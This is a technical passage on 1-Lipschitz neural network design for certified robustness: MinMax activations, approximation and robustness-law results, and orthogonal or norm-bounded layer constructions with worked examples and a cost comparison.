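A layer is gradient norm preserving if it passes gradients backward without shrinking them. Orthogonal matrices have this property, but spectral normalisation doesn't guarantee it because it fixes only the largest singular value. Anil and colleagues prove that if a capped network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, each weight matrix can be replaced with one whose singular values all equal one, without changing the function. Requiring orthogonal weights therefore doesn't reduce the set of such functions the network can represent. The activation function must also preserve the gradient.

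### GroupSort and MinMax

GroupSort, the activation function that Anil and colleagues propose, divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two it is called MinMax (they write MaxMin), and it puts the smaller value of each pair first. Take the vector (3, −4, −1, 2):

| | Output | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Before activation | (3, −4, −1, 2) | 5.48 |
| ReLU | (3, 0, 0, 2) | 3.61 |
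| MinMax | (−4, 3, −1, 2) | 5.48 |

MinMax swaps the first pair and leaves the second unchanged. Suppose the gradient arriving from the next layer is (1, 2, 2, 4), which has length 5. ReLU passes back (1, 0, 0, 4), which has length 4.12. MinMax undoes the swap and passes back (2, 1, 2, 4), which still has length 5. MinMax never changes the gradient's length because it only rearranges the entries. It is still nonlinear, because whether it swaps a pair depends on the input.

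MinMax also solves the problem with the absolute value. The first linear layer maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2), and MinMax sorts the result into (−|x|/√2, |x|/√2). The second linear layer subtracts the first entry from the second and divides by √2, which gives |x|. Both linear layers have norm 1.

Anil and colleagues compared activation functions on a task where the best answer is known. They chose pairs of distributions and trained each network to make its average output on one as much larger as possible than its average output on the other. The best 1-Lipschitz function for the task is a cone with slope 1, which achieves a difference of exactly 1. All the networks had norm-constrained weights:

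| Activation | 128 inputs, 3 layers | 128 inputs, 7 layers | 512 inputs, 3 layers | 512 inputs, 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MinMax | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Sorting the whole layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Sorting a whole layer did best here, but Anil and colleagues report that it is often harder to train than MinMax.

A cone needs a slope of 1 everywhere, but a classifier for real images may not need the maximum slope everywhere. So they also trained MNIST classifiers with orthogonal weights and a Lipschitz constant of at most 10. The largest slopes measured at the training images were close to 10 with GroupSort but only about 8 with ReLU. The ReLU network lost less slope than in the cone task, but it had also adapted to the constraint by keeping many more of its units on, which makes it closer to linear.

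### The approximation theorem

Anil and colleagues prove that MinMax networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, as closely as one likes, on any closed and bounded set of inputs. For Euclidean distance, the theorem uses networks that meet two conditions:

- Each row of the first weight matrix has Euclidean length at most 1.
- In every later matrix, the absolute values of the entries in each row add up to at most 1.

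The proof approximates the target function using maxima and minima of affine functions. For any two inputs, some affine function with slope at most 1 matches the target at both. Finitely many of these functions can be chosen so that their minimum is nowhere more than ε above the target. Finitely many such minima can then be chosen so that their maximum is within ε of the target everywhere. A MinMax network can compute each maximum or minimum by running two networks side by side and sorting their outputs.

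The theorem's conditions differ from the usual limit on spectral norms, and the proof doesn't work under that limit because placing two first layers side by side can raise the spectral norm to √2, even if each has norm 1. Anil and colleagues left open whether MinMax networks with spectral norms of at most 1 can also approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, though in experiments they found no function that such networks failed to fit. In 2026, Brau and colleagues still described extending the result to the Euclidean setting as "not immediate". The theorem supports the design of most practical networks but doesn't cover them, because they use orthogonal matrices.

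It also gives no limit on the network's size. In *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks*, González-Sanz, Kunkel and Langer (2026) work out how many weights are needed for an error of ε while the Lipschitz constant stays bounded. For functions of q variables with α bounded derivatives, the number is of order ε^(−q/α). With one derivative and ε = 0.1, this is about 100 for two variables but 10³⁰⁷² for the 3,072 variables of a CIFAR image. Smoother functions need far fewer weights, but nobody knows how smooth a good image classifier has to be.

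The required depth is also unclear. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) points out that networks without a norm constraint need only two layers to approximate any continuous function, but that there was no such result for 1-Lipschitz networks of any fixed depth.

The restriction to one output matters because a classifier has one score per class. A separate scalar network can compute each score, but the combined Lipschitz constant can then be as large as the square root of the number of outputs, as *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026) notes for GroupSort networks. For ten classes this is about 3.16. The certificate doesn't need that constant, because dividing the margin by 2 is valid when each score is 1-Lipschitz, so the theorem does cover these classifiers. According to Brau and colleagues, it is still unknown whether networks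 whose whole score vector is 1-Lipschitz can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with several outputs.

### ReLU with skip connections

ReLU is not the problem by itself. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, prove that residual networks with ReLU can also approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output. Their blocks compute

x − τ · Wᵀ · ReLU(Wx + b),

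with ‖W‖ at most 1 and τ between 0 and 2, which makes each block 1-Lipschitz.

One such block, with W the row (−1/√2, 1/√2), b = 0 and τ = 2, sorts a pair of numbers so that the larger comes first. For the input (1, 3), Wx is √2, and the block subtracts 2√2 · (−1/√2, 1/√2) = (−2, 2), which gives (3, 1). For the input (3, 1), Wx is negative, so ReLU returns zero and the pair is unchanged. The skip connection carries the values that ReLU would otherwise delete.

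In Murari and colleagues' first theorem, width and depth are unlimited, and the network as a whole must be 1-Lipschitz, but its first linear layer has no norm cap of its own. The constraint on the whole network is hard to enforce in training. Earlier networks of this type cap the first layer's norm at 1, and the theorem doesn't show that these can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. A second theorem sets explicit limits on every layer and needs a width of only d + 3 for d inputs, but it adds linear maps between the blocks. For functions with several outputs, they show that similar networks can get arbitrarily close to any 1-Lipschitz function, but not that the networks themselves are 1-Lipschitz.

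### The law of robustness

A network can also be too small to fit its training data with a low Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting n noisy labels in dimension d with p parameters requires a constant of order at least

√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. About n parameters are normally enough to fit n labels, but the constant is then of order √d. Keeping it at a fixed size takes about nd parameters, which is 154 million for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

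The proof starts with one fixed function f with constant L. In high dimensions, a function with a small constant takes nearly the same value at most inputs, so it rarely matches random labels of 1 and −1. The probability that it matches all n of them is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters behaves like a collection of roughly e^p functions. The probability that any of them matches all the labels is therefore at most about e^(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p.

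This bound is close to the best possible. Bubeck and Sellke construct a function with n(d + 1) parameters that fits all the labels with a bounded Lipschitz constant, by placing a small bump at each training point. With fewer parameters, first projecting the inputs to a lower dimension gives a Lipschitz constant within a fixed factor of the bound.

The law is consistent with the signed-distance argument. Dividing a fitted function by its Lipschitz constant L makes it 1-Lipschitz and shrinks scores near ±1 to near ±1/L without changing their signs. The law therefore limits the size of the certified radii at the fitted labels, but a 1-Lipschitz network can still get those labels right.

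#### The premises

The first of the theorem's three premises is that the function depends smoothly on its parameters and that the parameters aren't enormous. Bubeck and Sellke show that three-layer networks can violate the law if their weights may be arbitrarily large.

The second premise is isoperimetry: every 1-Lipschitz function of a random input stays within about 1/√d of its average, with Gaussian tails. This holds for high-dimensional Gaussians and for uniform distributions on spheres and cubes, scaled so that inputs have a typical size of about 1. It is unknown whether it holds for photographs. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, shows that weaker, exponential tails are enough if the number of parameters isn't too large compared with n. Without isoperimetry, for arbitrary bounded inputs, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*,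 prove a much weaker bound of order √(n/p), which no longer implies that more than about n parameters are needed. Their other bound, n^(1/d), doesn't depend on p, but for CIFAR-10 it is only about 1.004 before constants.

The third premise is that the labels are noisy, and the law applies only to functions that fit the data below the noise level. Suppose the labels are 1 and −1, and 10% of them are flipped at random. The best prediction that ignores the individual flips is 0.8 or −0.8, and its mean squared error is 0.36. To get below 0.36 by a fixed amount, a function has to fit some of the flips. Under the law, this requires either many parameters or a steep function.

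The law covers any fit whose error is clearly below the noise level, whether or not the fit is exact. Dirksen and colleagues object that it requires an exact fit, so an approximate one might avoid it. Their objection holds if training stops before the error falls that far. Bubeck and Sellke also say that early stopping could avoid the law, and cite experiments that support this. A classifier that does not fit the wrong labels in its training data does not need the extra parameters.

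#### Parameters, not depth

The law has no separate term for depth. Peter's version makes this explicit. It replaces p with

Q = p · ln(48WJ/ε) + ln(16/δ),

where W is the diameter of the set of allowed weights, J measures how fast the output can change with the weights, ε is how far the error is below the noise level, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Depth can increase J exponentially, but the logarithm turns this into a factor proportional to depth. At a fixed number of parameters, greater depth can therefore only weaken this lower bound, by roughly the square root of the depth. The law gives no reason to expect that deeper networks need larger constants.

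The constants in the proof also make the bound very weak for actual networks. Peter's lower bound is (ε/512) · √(nd/Q), divided by a constant that depends on the input distribution. Even if ε and that constant both equal 1, the bound for CIFAR-10 exceeds 1 only for models with fewer than about 150 parameters. The bound is useful for showing how the required Lipschitz constant scales.

Bubeck and Sellke make numerical comparisons, which they call highly speculative. They replace the number of pixels with an effective dimension, because images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. For MNIST, an effective dimension of 15 to 150 gives a requirement of one to ten million parameters. In the experiments they cite, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. For ImageNet, they predict that robust models need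 10 to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times more than the robust networks of 2021 had. This prediction depends heavily on the assumed dimension. They also cite an estimated dimension of 40 for ImageNet, which would require only 560 million parameters, a size that networks had already reached.

Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness either. In work by Bombari and colleagues (2023), cited by Peter, one type of model remained sensitive to small changes in its input however many parameters it had, while another met the law once it had about nd parameters.

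### Per-pixel perturbations

Capped networks have a more serious limitation under per-pixel limits, which use the ℓ∞ distance, the largest difference between two inputs in any coordinate. A linear layer is 1-Lipschitz for this distance if the absolute values in each row of its matrix add up to at most 1. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, proved limits on such networks by studying how well they represent Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1.

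The OR function shows the problem. It is 0 if all d coordinates of the input are 0, and 1 if any coordinate is 1. The all-zero input is at ℓ∞ distance 1 from each of the d inputs with a single 1, so an ideal classifier certifies a radius of 1/2 at all d + 1 points.

As the d input coordinates switch from 0 to 1 one after another, each unit's value changes, and the sizes of those changes add up to a total for that unit. An input coordinate has a total of 1, because it changes only at its own switch. A linear layer can't increase the largest total if the absolute values in each row add up to at most 1, and neither can an activation function that acts on one coordinate at a time with constant at most 1. The output's total is therefore at most 1 at any depth, so at least one of the d switches changes the score by 1/d or less. The certified radii of the points just before and after that switch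 add up to at most 1/d, so one of them is at most 1/(2d). This bound is 1/4 for two coordinates, half the ideal radius, and about 0.00016 for 3,072.

MinMax avoids this limit because it combines two coordinates. The total for a maximum can be as large as the sum of the totals for its two inputs, so each MinMax layer can double the total, which adds expressive power without increasing the Lipschitz constant. Certifying the full radius of 1/2 for 3,072 inputs requires a total of 3,072, and therefore at least 12 MinMax layers, since 2¹¹ is only 2,048.

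Zhang, Cai and colleagues had already proposed a different design in 2021, in *Towards certifying l-infinity robustness using neural networks with l-inf-dist neurons*. Each unit measures the ℓ∞ distance from its input x to a learned vector w and adds a number b:

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b.

By the triangle inequality, moving x by some ℓ∞ distance changes u by at most that distance. Every unit is therefore 1-Lipschitz for any weights, and a network of such units needs no norm caps at any depth. With w = 0 and b = −1/2, a single unit solves the OR problem, scoring −1/2 at the all-zero input and 1/2 at every other input. These networks are harder to train because the distance depends only on the coordinate where x and w differ most, so the gradient for each training image is nonzero for only one entry of w.

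## Layers with Lipschitz constant one by construction

A norm cap brings a weight matrix back within the limit after a gradient step has pushed it over. Alternatively, a layer can be designed to stay within the limit for any values of its trainable parameters.

### Free parameters and admissible weights

The trainable numbers form an ordinary matrix θ without restrictions. A fixed formula Φ turns it into the matrix that the layer applies:

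W = Φ(θ), with ‖W‖ ≤ 1 for every θ.

Gradient descent updates θ as in any other network, and backpropagation passes the gradient through Φ. If the activation functions also have constant 1, the product bound is 1 at any depth and throughout training. The certified radius is then the margin divided by √2. After training, one can compute W once and store it. Brau and colleagues point out that for dense layers, Φ then adds no computation to a prediction.

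Spectral normalisation fits this description, with Φ(θ) = θ/‖θ‖, but it fixes only the largest singular value at 1. Applied to the misaligned pair from earlier, it turns diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2) into diag(1, 0.25) and diag(0.25, 1). The product bound is now 1, but each pair divides every input by 4. After ten layers (five pairs), the true Lipschitz constant is 1/1,024, and the margins have shrunk with it.

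Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss. Each one preserves the length of every vector, so their product does too, and its norm is exactly 1. Alignment between layers no longer matters, because no direction is stretched more than any other. MinMax only rearranges entries, so at each input it acts like another orthogonal matrix. If the last layer has perpendicular rows of length 1, the difference between two class scores has a gradient of norm exactly √2 at almost every input, which matches the bound used in the certificate. The certified radius can still be smaller than the true distance to the boundary, since the steepest direction may change between the input and the boundary.

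This argument needs every layer before the end of the network to have at least as many outputs as inputs. A layer with more outputs than inputs can preserve the length of every vector. A layer with fewer outputs must send some directions to zero, though it can still avoid lengthening any vector if its rows are perpendicular and have length 1. Even two layers that are each as close to orthogonal as their shape allows can together lose all information about the input. For example, if the first maps x to (x, 0) and the second keeps only the second entry, the output is always 0.

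### Rotations from skew-symmetric matrices

A matrix A is skew-symmetric if Aᵀ = −A. Any square matrix θ gives a skew-symmetric matrix A = θ − θᵀ, and two well-known formulas turn A into an orthogonal matrix.

*Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (2021), or SOC, uses the matrix exponential:

W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

Since A is skew-symmetric, the transpose of W = exp(A) is exp(−A), which is the inverse of W. W is therefore orthogonal.

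*Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (2021) uses a formula without an infinite series:

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The matrix I + A is always invertible. Because A is skew-symmetric, xᵀAx = 0, so xᵀ(I + A)x = ‖x‖², and (I + A)x is nonzero whenever x is nonzero. Transposing W flips the sign of A in both factors, and because the factors commute, Wᵀ is the inverse of W.

Take θ with rows (1, 0.2) and (0.7, 3). Then:

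- A = θ − θᵀ has rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0).
- I − A has rows (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1).
- (I + A)⁻¹ has rows (0.8, 0.4) and (−0.4, 0.8).
- W has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6).

The rows of W are perpendicular and each has length 1. W rotates the plane clockwise by about 53 degrees. The diagonal entries of θ (1 and 3) do not affect W because they cancel in θ − θᵀ.

With a in place of 0.5, the Cayley transform rotates by 2·arctan(a), which approaches a half turn but never reaches it. The exponential rotates by a radians, so it can produce any rotation. Neither formula can produce a single reflection, such as flipping the sign of one coordinate, because both always give a matrix with determinant 1.

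### The polar factor

Xu, Li and Li (2022), in *LOT*, start from an unrestricted matrix V and compute

W = (VVᵀ)^(−1/2) · V.

This keeps the singular vectors of V and sets all its singular values to 1. The result, W, is the orthogonal matrix closest to V, known as the polar factor of V. The formula can produce reflections, and doubling V leaves W unchanged. In SOC, by contrast, a small θ gives a W close to the identity. Xu and colleagues argue that this biases SOC's layers, because SOC has to keep θ small for the series to converge quickly.

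The inverse square root is the expensive part. LOT computes it with Newton's method, starting from Y = VVᵀ and Z = I and repeating

Y ← ½ · Y(3I − ZY), Z ← ½ · (3I − ZY)Z.

Suppose V has a singular value of 0.5. The matching value in VVᵀ is 0.25, and the one in Z starts at 1 and becomes 1.38, 1.74, 1.95 and 2.00 over four iterations. Multiplying 0.5 by 2 gives the required 1. Very small singular values take many more iterations, and rounding errors can then make the result inaccurate. Xu and colleagues therefore start most layers at the identity and recompute the final weights in double precision.

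A method for dense layers that needs less computation uses the Cholesky factorisation, which writes VVᵀ as LLᵀ with L lower triangular. The matrix W = L⁻¹V is then orthogonal, since WWᵀ = L⁻¹LLᵀ(L⁻¹)ᵀ = I. The method requires one factorisation and no iteration.

### Block reflectors

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, also avoid iteration. Their BRO layer uses a tall matrix V with m rows and n columns, where n is smaller than m:

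W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The matrix P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the space spanned by the n columns of V. W = I − 2P therefore reverses the part of a vector that lies in that space and leaves the part orthogonal to it unchanged. Applying W twice restores the original vector, because P² = P gives (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P = I. For example, if V is the single column (1, 2), W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). It sends (1, 2) to (−1, −2) and leaves (2, −1) unchanged.

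The formula requires inverting only an n × n matrix, and Lai and colleagues set n between an eighth and a half of m. If V were square, W would always be −I, so training V would have no effect.

One BRO layer can't represent every orthogonal matrix, because each eigenvalue of the layer's matrix is 1 or −1. It can't represent a rotation by 53 degrees, for example. Two reflections in a row can produce any rotation of the plane, but a network places an activation function between them. Lai and colleagues found that deep networks of BRO layers still performed about as well as those built from SOC or LOT.

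### Convolutions through the Fourier transform

Making the kernel's weights orthogonal doesn't make the convolution orthogonal, because the windows overlap. The Fourier transform avoids this problem by splitting a convolution that wraps around at the edges into one small matrix per frequency, as described earlier. Since the transform preserves lengths up to a constant factor, the convolution is orthogonal exactly when all the small matrices are unitary, which is the equivalent of orthogonal for matrices with complex entries.

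Cayley, LOT and BRO layers all work this way:

1. Pad the kernel with zeros to the size of the image.
2. Transform the kernel and the image.
3. Apply the matrix formula to the kernel's matrix at each frequency.
4. Multiply each result by the image's channel values at that frequency.
5. Transform back.

The matrices at opposite frequencies are complex conjugates, and the formulas preserve this relationship, so the output is real and a program needs to process only half of the frequencies.

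Wrapping around mixes the left edge of an image with the right edge, so Xu and colleagues add a border of zeros first and cut it off afterwards. Cutting off entries never makes a vector longer, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is still at most 1, but the layer no longer preserves the length of every vector.

The memory and computation required depend on the image size. On a 32 × 32 grid, the 36,864 weights of the 64-channel layer from the earlier example become matrices with about 4.2 million entries in total. A 224 × 224 grid requires 50,176 matrices with 206 million entries in total. The new kernel usually covers the whole image, so converting it back into an ordinary small convolution isn't practical.

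### Convolutions without the Fourier transform

SOC applies the exponential series directly to the image. It makes a kernel K whose convolution is skew-symmetric and computes

x + K∗x + K∗K∗x/2 + K∗K∗K∗x/6 + …

Each further term takes one more convolution. SOC usually uses five terms during training and twelve for predictions, according to *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024). Because SOC first scales K so that its norm is at most 1, the omitted terms have a total norm of at most 0.01 after five terms and about two billionths after twelve. *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (2022) sped up training by showing that backpropagation needs only one convolution to compute the weight gradient, however many the forward pass uses.

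BCOP, the method of Li and colleagues (2019), assembles an orthogonal kernel from tiny ones. Let xᵢ be the vector of channel values at pixel i in a row of pixels, and let N be a projection, a symmetric matrix with N² = N. A kernel two pixels wide computes

N · xᵢ + (I − N) · xᵢ₊₁.

N keeps the part of a vector that lies in certain directions, and I − N keeps the rest. The kernel shifts one of these parts by one pixel and leaves the other in place. The two terms summed in each output pixel are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add. If the row wraps around at its ends, each input pixel xᵢ contributes ‖N · xᵢ‖² at one position and ‖(I − N) · xᵢ‖² at the next. These add up to ‖xᵢ‖², so the total length of the row is unchanged.

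For a 3 × 3 kernel, BCOP combines two horizontal kernels of this type, two vertical ones and an orthogonal matrix that mixes the channels at each pixel. It merges all five into a single kernel with the same effect as applying them one after another. The merging takes some computation after every update, but prediction then needs only one ordinary convolution. The method has about 3c² parameters for c channels, compared with 9c² in an unrestricted 3 × 3 layer, and it can't represent every orthogonal convolution.

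Many networks also use strided convolutions, which move the kernel several pixels at a time to shrink the image. Most orthogonal layers imitate a stride of 2 by stacking each 2 × 2 patch into channels, which quadruples the number of channels. The computation needed to build the weights grows with the cube of that number, so it increases 64-fold. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) avoids this stacking. When the stride equals the kernel size, the windows don't overlap, so it is enough to make the reshaped kernel orthogonal. The paper's method, AOC, merges such a kernel with a BCOP kernel to get other kernel sizes.

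### AOL: rescaling the columns

A layer can also have a guaranteed constant of at most 1 without being orthogonal. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, multiply each column of an unrestricted matrix P by its own factor:

W = PD, with dᵢ = 1/√(Σⱼ |sᵢⱼ|),

where D is the diagonal matrix of the factors dᵢ, and sᵢⱼ is the entry of PᵀP in row i and column j.

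The proof uses only the fact that 2ab is at most a² + b². The squared length of PDx is the sum of sᵢⱼ · dᵢxᵢ · dⱼxⱼ over all i and j. Each term is at most |sᵢⱼ| times the average of (dᵢxᵢ)² and (dⱼxⱼ)². Adding them all up gives at most

Σᵢ dᵢ² · xᵢ² · Σⱼ |sᵢⱼ| = Σᵢ xᵢ² = ‖x‖².

If the columns of P are perpendicular, AOL's rescaling gives them all length 1, and the layer preserves the length of its input. For example, AOL turns diag(2, 0.5) into the identity, while spectral normalisation turns it into diag(1, 0.25). Columns that are not perpendicular come out shorter than necessary, which reduces the margins, so making them perpendicular can lower the training loss. Prach and Lampert found that the trained matrices were close to orthogonal.

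For a convolution, the entries of PᵀP come from convolving the kernel with itself. AOL therefore needs no Fourier transform or iteration, and the rescaled kernel works as an ordinary convolution.

### CPL and SLL: residual layers

An ordinary residual block x + g(x) has the bound 1 + K. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) introduced the convex potential layer, or CPL, which brings this down to 1 by subtracting a branch of a particular form:

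x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀ · ReLU(Wx + b).

With W = 1 and b = 0, this is x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. The blocks of Murari and colleagues described earlier have the same form.

To see why the constant is at most 1, take two inputs that differ by Δx. Let Δv = WΔx be the difference before the ReLU and Δz the difference after it. The squared distance between the two outputs is

‖Δx‖² − (4/‖W‖²) · Δv·Δz + (4/‖W‖⁴) · ‖WᵀΔz‖².

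The last term is at most (4/‖W‖²) · ‖Δz‖², because Wᵀ has the same norm as W. The whole expression is therefore at most

‖Δx‖² − (4/‖W‖²) · Δz·(Δv − Δz).

By the inequality that LipSDP uses, Δz·(Δv − Δz) is never negative, so the outputs are no further apart than the inputs.

CPL finds ‖W‖ by power iteration. SLL, from *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), replaces this single number with a separate factor for each hidden unit:

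x − 2Wᵀ · T · ReLU(Wx + b), with tᵢ = 1/Σⱼ (|sᵢⱼ| · qⱼ/qᵢ).

Here T is the diagonal matrix of the factors tᵢ, sᵢⱼ is an entry of WWᵀ, and the qᵢ are learned positive numbers. The argument used for AOL shows that ‖WᵀTΔz‖² is at most Σ tᵢ · Δzᵢ². The rest of the proof is the same as for CPL, with tᵢ in place of 1/‖W‖². The factors tᵢ have the same role as LipSDP's weights λ, but the formula gives valid values without the need to solve a semidefinite program.

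### The Sandwich layer

Wang and Manchester's Sandwich layer (2023) also treats the weights and the ReLU together. The technical appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024) gives it as

√2 · Aᵀ · Ψ · ReLU(√2 · Ψ⁻¹ · Bx + b),

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers. An extended Cayley transform produces A and B together, so that AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

At a given input, the layer's matrix of partial derivatives is 2AᵀSB, where S is again the diagonal matrix that marks which units are active. Ψ cancels because diagonal matrices commute. For any vectors x and y of length 1, let p = Ay and q = Bx. In each coordinate, 4pᵢqᵢ is at most (pᵢ + qᵢ)², so the sum of 4pᵢqᵢ over the active units is at most ‖Ay + Bx‖². By the condition on A and B, this is at most ‖y‖² + ‖x‖² = 2. Since yᵀ(2AᵀSB)x is half of that sum, it is at most 1, and so is the layer's Lipschitz constant.

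This layer can represent functions that capped ReLU layers can't, such as the absolute value. It computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x| when B is the column (1, −1)/√2, A is the column (1, 1)/√2, Ψ is the identity and b is zero.

The Sandwich layer proved hard to train in practice. In a small network of these layers, Prach and colleagues measured a gradient norm of 0.18 at the last layer and 0.0000003 at the first, and they left the Sandwich layer out of their main comparison. They saw no sign of vanishing gradients with AOL, CPL or SLL, although these layers can also shrink distances.

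### The linear residual block of LiResNet

LiResNet, which Hu, Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the activation function from the residual branch. Each block computes x + Kx, where K is a convolution, and the activation comes after the sum. Because the block is a single linear map, I + K, power iteration can estimate its norm directly, without the triangle inequality that makes the usual bound for residual blocks loose.

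Adding the input x to a convolution's output is the same as adding 1 to the kernel's middle weight. For example, the one-dimensional kernel (0.1, −0.4, 0.1) has norm 0.6, so the usual bound for the residual block is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. The combined kernel is (0.1, 0.6, 0.1), and its norm is only 0.8, half the bound.

Unlike the other layers described here, the LiResNet block can have a norm above 1. LiResNet multiplies the norms of its blocks and includes the product in the training loss, so its bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is known but not fixed in advance. The product may still overestimate that constant.

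### LipNeXt: moving along the orthogonal matrices

Every formula Φ takes time to compute in each forward and backward pass. Hu and colleagues use no such formula in LipNeXt. Instead, the trainable matrix X starts out orthogonal, and every update moves it to another orthogonal matrix.

Let G be the ordinary gradient of the loss with respect to X. Subtracting a multiple of G would usually make X non-orthogonal. The method therefore splits XᵀG into a symmetric part and a skew-symmetric part A. The symmetric part would stretch or shrink X, so the method discards it and keeps only XA, the projected gradient. It then updates

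X ← X · exp(−ηA),

where η sets the step size. The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, so the new X is orthogonal too.

Suppose X is the 2 × 2 identity, G has rows (3, −1) and (5, 2), and η is 0.01. An ordinary gradient step would give a matrix with rows (0.97, 0.01) and (−0.05, 0.98), which isn't orthogonal. The skew-symmetric part of G has rows (0, −3) and (3, 0), so the projected update rotates X by 0.03 radians.

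Computing a full matrix exponential at every step would be slow, but large networks train with small steps, so a few terms of the series are enough. If the exponent has a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) below 0.05, LipNeXt uses only I + A + A²/2, where A is now the whole exponent. It adds the third-order term for norms up to 0.25 and the fourth-order term for norms up to 1, and computes the full exponential for larger norms. The update takes at most five extra matrix multiplications.

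The shortest series makes each singular value too large by at most two parts in ten million per step, which can add up to 0.02% over 1,000 steps. To stop the error from accumulating, the method computes the singular value decomposition of X after each epoch and resets all the singular values to 1. The result is the polar factor, which LOT computes at every step.

Hu and colleagues also adapted Lookahead, which steadies training by averaging the current weights with earlier ones every few steps. The average of two orthogonal matrices usually isn't orthogonal. For example, the average of I and −I is zero. So the method returns to the earlier matrix and applies half the total rotation since then. Leaving out either the reset or the averaging lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points, depending on the radius.

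### Shifts in place of convolutions

The update works for square matrices, but according to Brau and colleagues, nobody has found an equivalent for convolution kernels. LipNeXt therefore uses no learned kernels. To mix neighbouring pixels, it shifts a quarter of the channels by one pixel, a sixteenth in each of the four directions, and leaves the rest in place. Shifting with wrap-around only rearranges values, so it doesn't change the length of any vector.

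Each block applies an orthogonal matrix R to the channels at every pixel, then a shift, then Rᵀ. Because the shift comes between them, R and Rᵀ don't cancel, and the block moves learned combinations of channels, much as BCOP's two-pixel kernels do. The block then applies a second orthogonal matrix, a bias and the activation function. Information travels one pixel per block, so a deep network can still relate distant parts of an image.

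Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a single-channel convolution that wraps around the image's edges preserves all lengths only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. This is true when the kernel is small compared with the image. To preserve lengths, a kernel must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. In one dimension, a kernel with more than one nonzero weight has a shifted copy that overlaps it only where the last nonzero weight of one meets the first nonzero weight of the other. The product of those two weights isn't zero, so the kernel and its copy aren't perpendicular. The theorem fails for kernels as large as the image. For example, subtracting 2/n times the sum of all n pixels from every pixel is also a convolution, and it preserves every length.

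Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 62.2% with no channels shifted to 85.0% with a quarter of them shifted, but was 79.0% with all of them shifted. Hu and colleagues suggest that shifting every channel destroys spatial information.

Transformers mix positions through attention, which averages vectors using weights that depend on the dot products between them. If one vector is near zero and the others are large, a small change in that vector changes its output by an amount that grows with the square of the others' size, so attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

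### The β-Abs activation and the rest of the network

LipNeXt's activation function, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the coordinates and leaves the others unchanged. Its slope in each coordinate is 1 or −1, so it preserves the gradient's norm, as MinMax does.

With β = 0.5, β-Abs is equivalent to MinMax up to a rotation. For example, rotating the pair (1, 3) by 45 degrees gives (−1.41, 2.83), taking the absolute value of the first entry gives (1.41, 2.83), and rotating back gives (3, 1), which is the original pair sorted in descending order. The network can learn these rotations as part of the orthogonal matrices on either side of the activation. Unlike MinMax, β-Abs has an adjustable amount of nonlinearity, and Hu and colleagues found that β = 0.75 worked best.

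The other parts of a network also need a constant of at most 1. LipNeXt reduces each channel to one number by taking its Euclidean length over all pixels, which can't change by more than the channel does. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025), a software library of 1-Lipschitz layers, replaces batch normalisation with a layer that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For skip connections, it provides a block that splits the channels in half, applies a 1-Lipschitz function to one half and passes the other through unchanged.

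### Memory, speed and the cost of a prediction

Prach and colleagues compared seven of these layers in the same convolutional architecture on an A100 graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. The table gives the leading term in the number of multiplications needed to build the weights for c channels, k × k kernels, an s × s grid and t internal iterations. The last two columns show how many passes through CIFAR-10 each network completed in two hours of training.

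| Layer | Work per image after training | Building the weights | Passes, 6 million parameters | Passes, 100 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 2 convolutions | s²c²k² | 797 | 194 |
| AOL | 1 convolution | c³k⁴ | 763 | 83 |
| SLL | 2 convolutions | c³k⁴ | 703 | 79 |
| SOC | about 12 convolutions | c²k²t | 336 | 77 |
| Cayley | Fourier transforms | s²c³ | 214 | 17 |
| BCOP | 1 convolution | c³k(t + k²) | 125 | 24 |
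| LOT | Fourier transforms | 4s²c³t | 68 | out of memory |

(BCOP's networks have the same width as the others but fewer parameters.)

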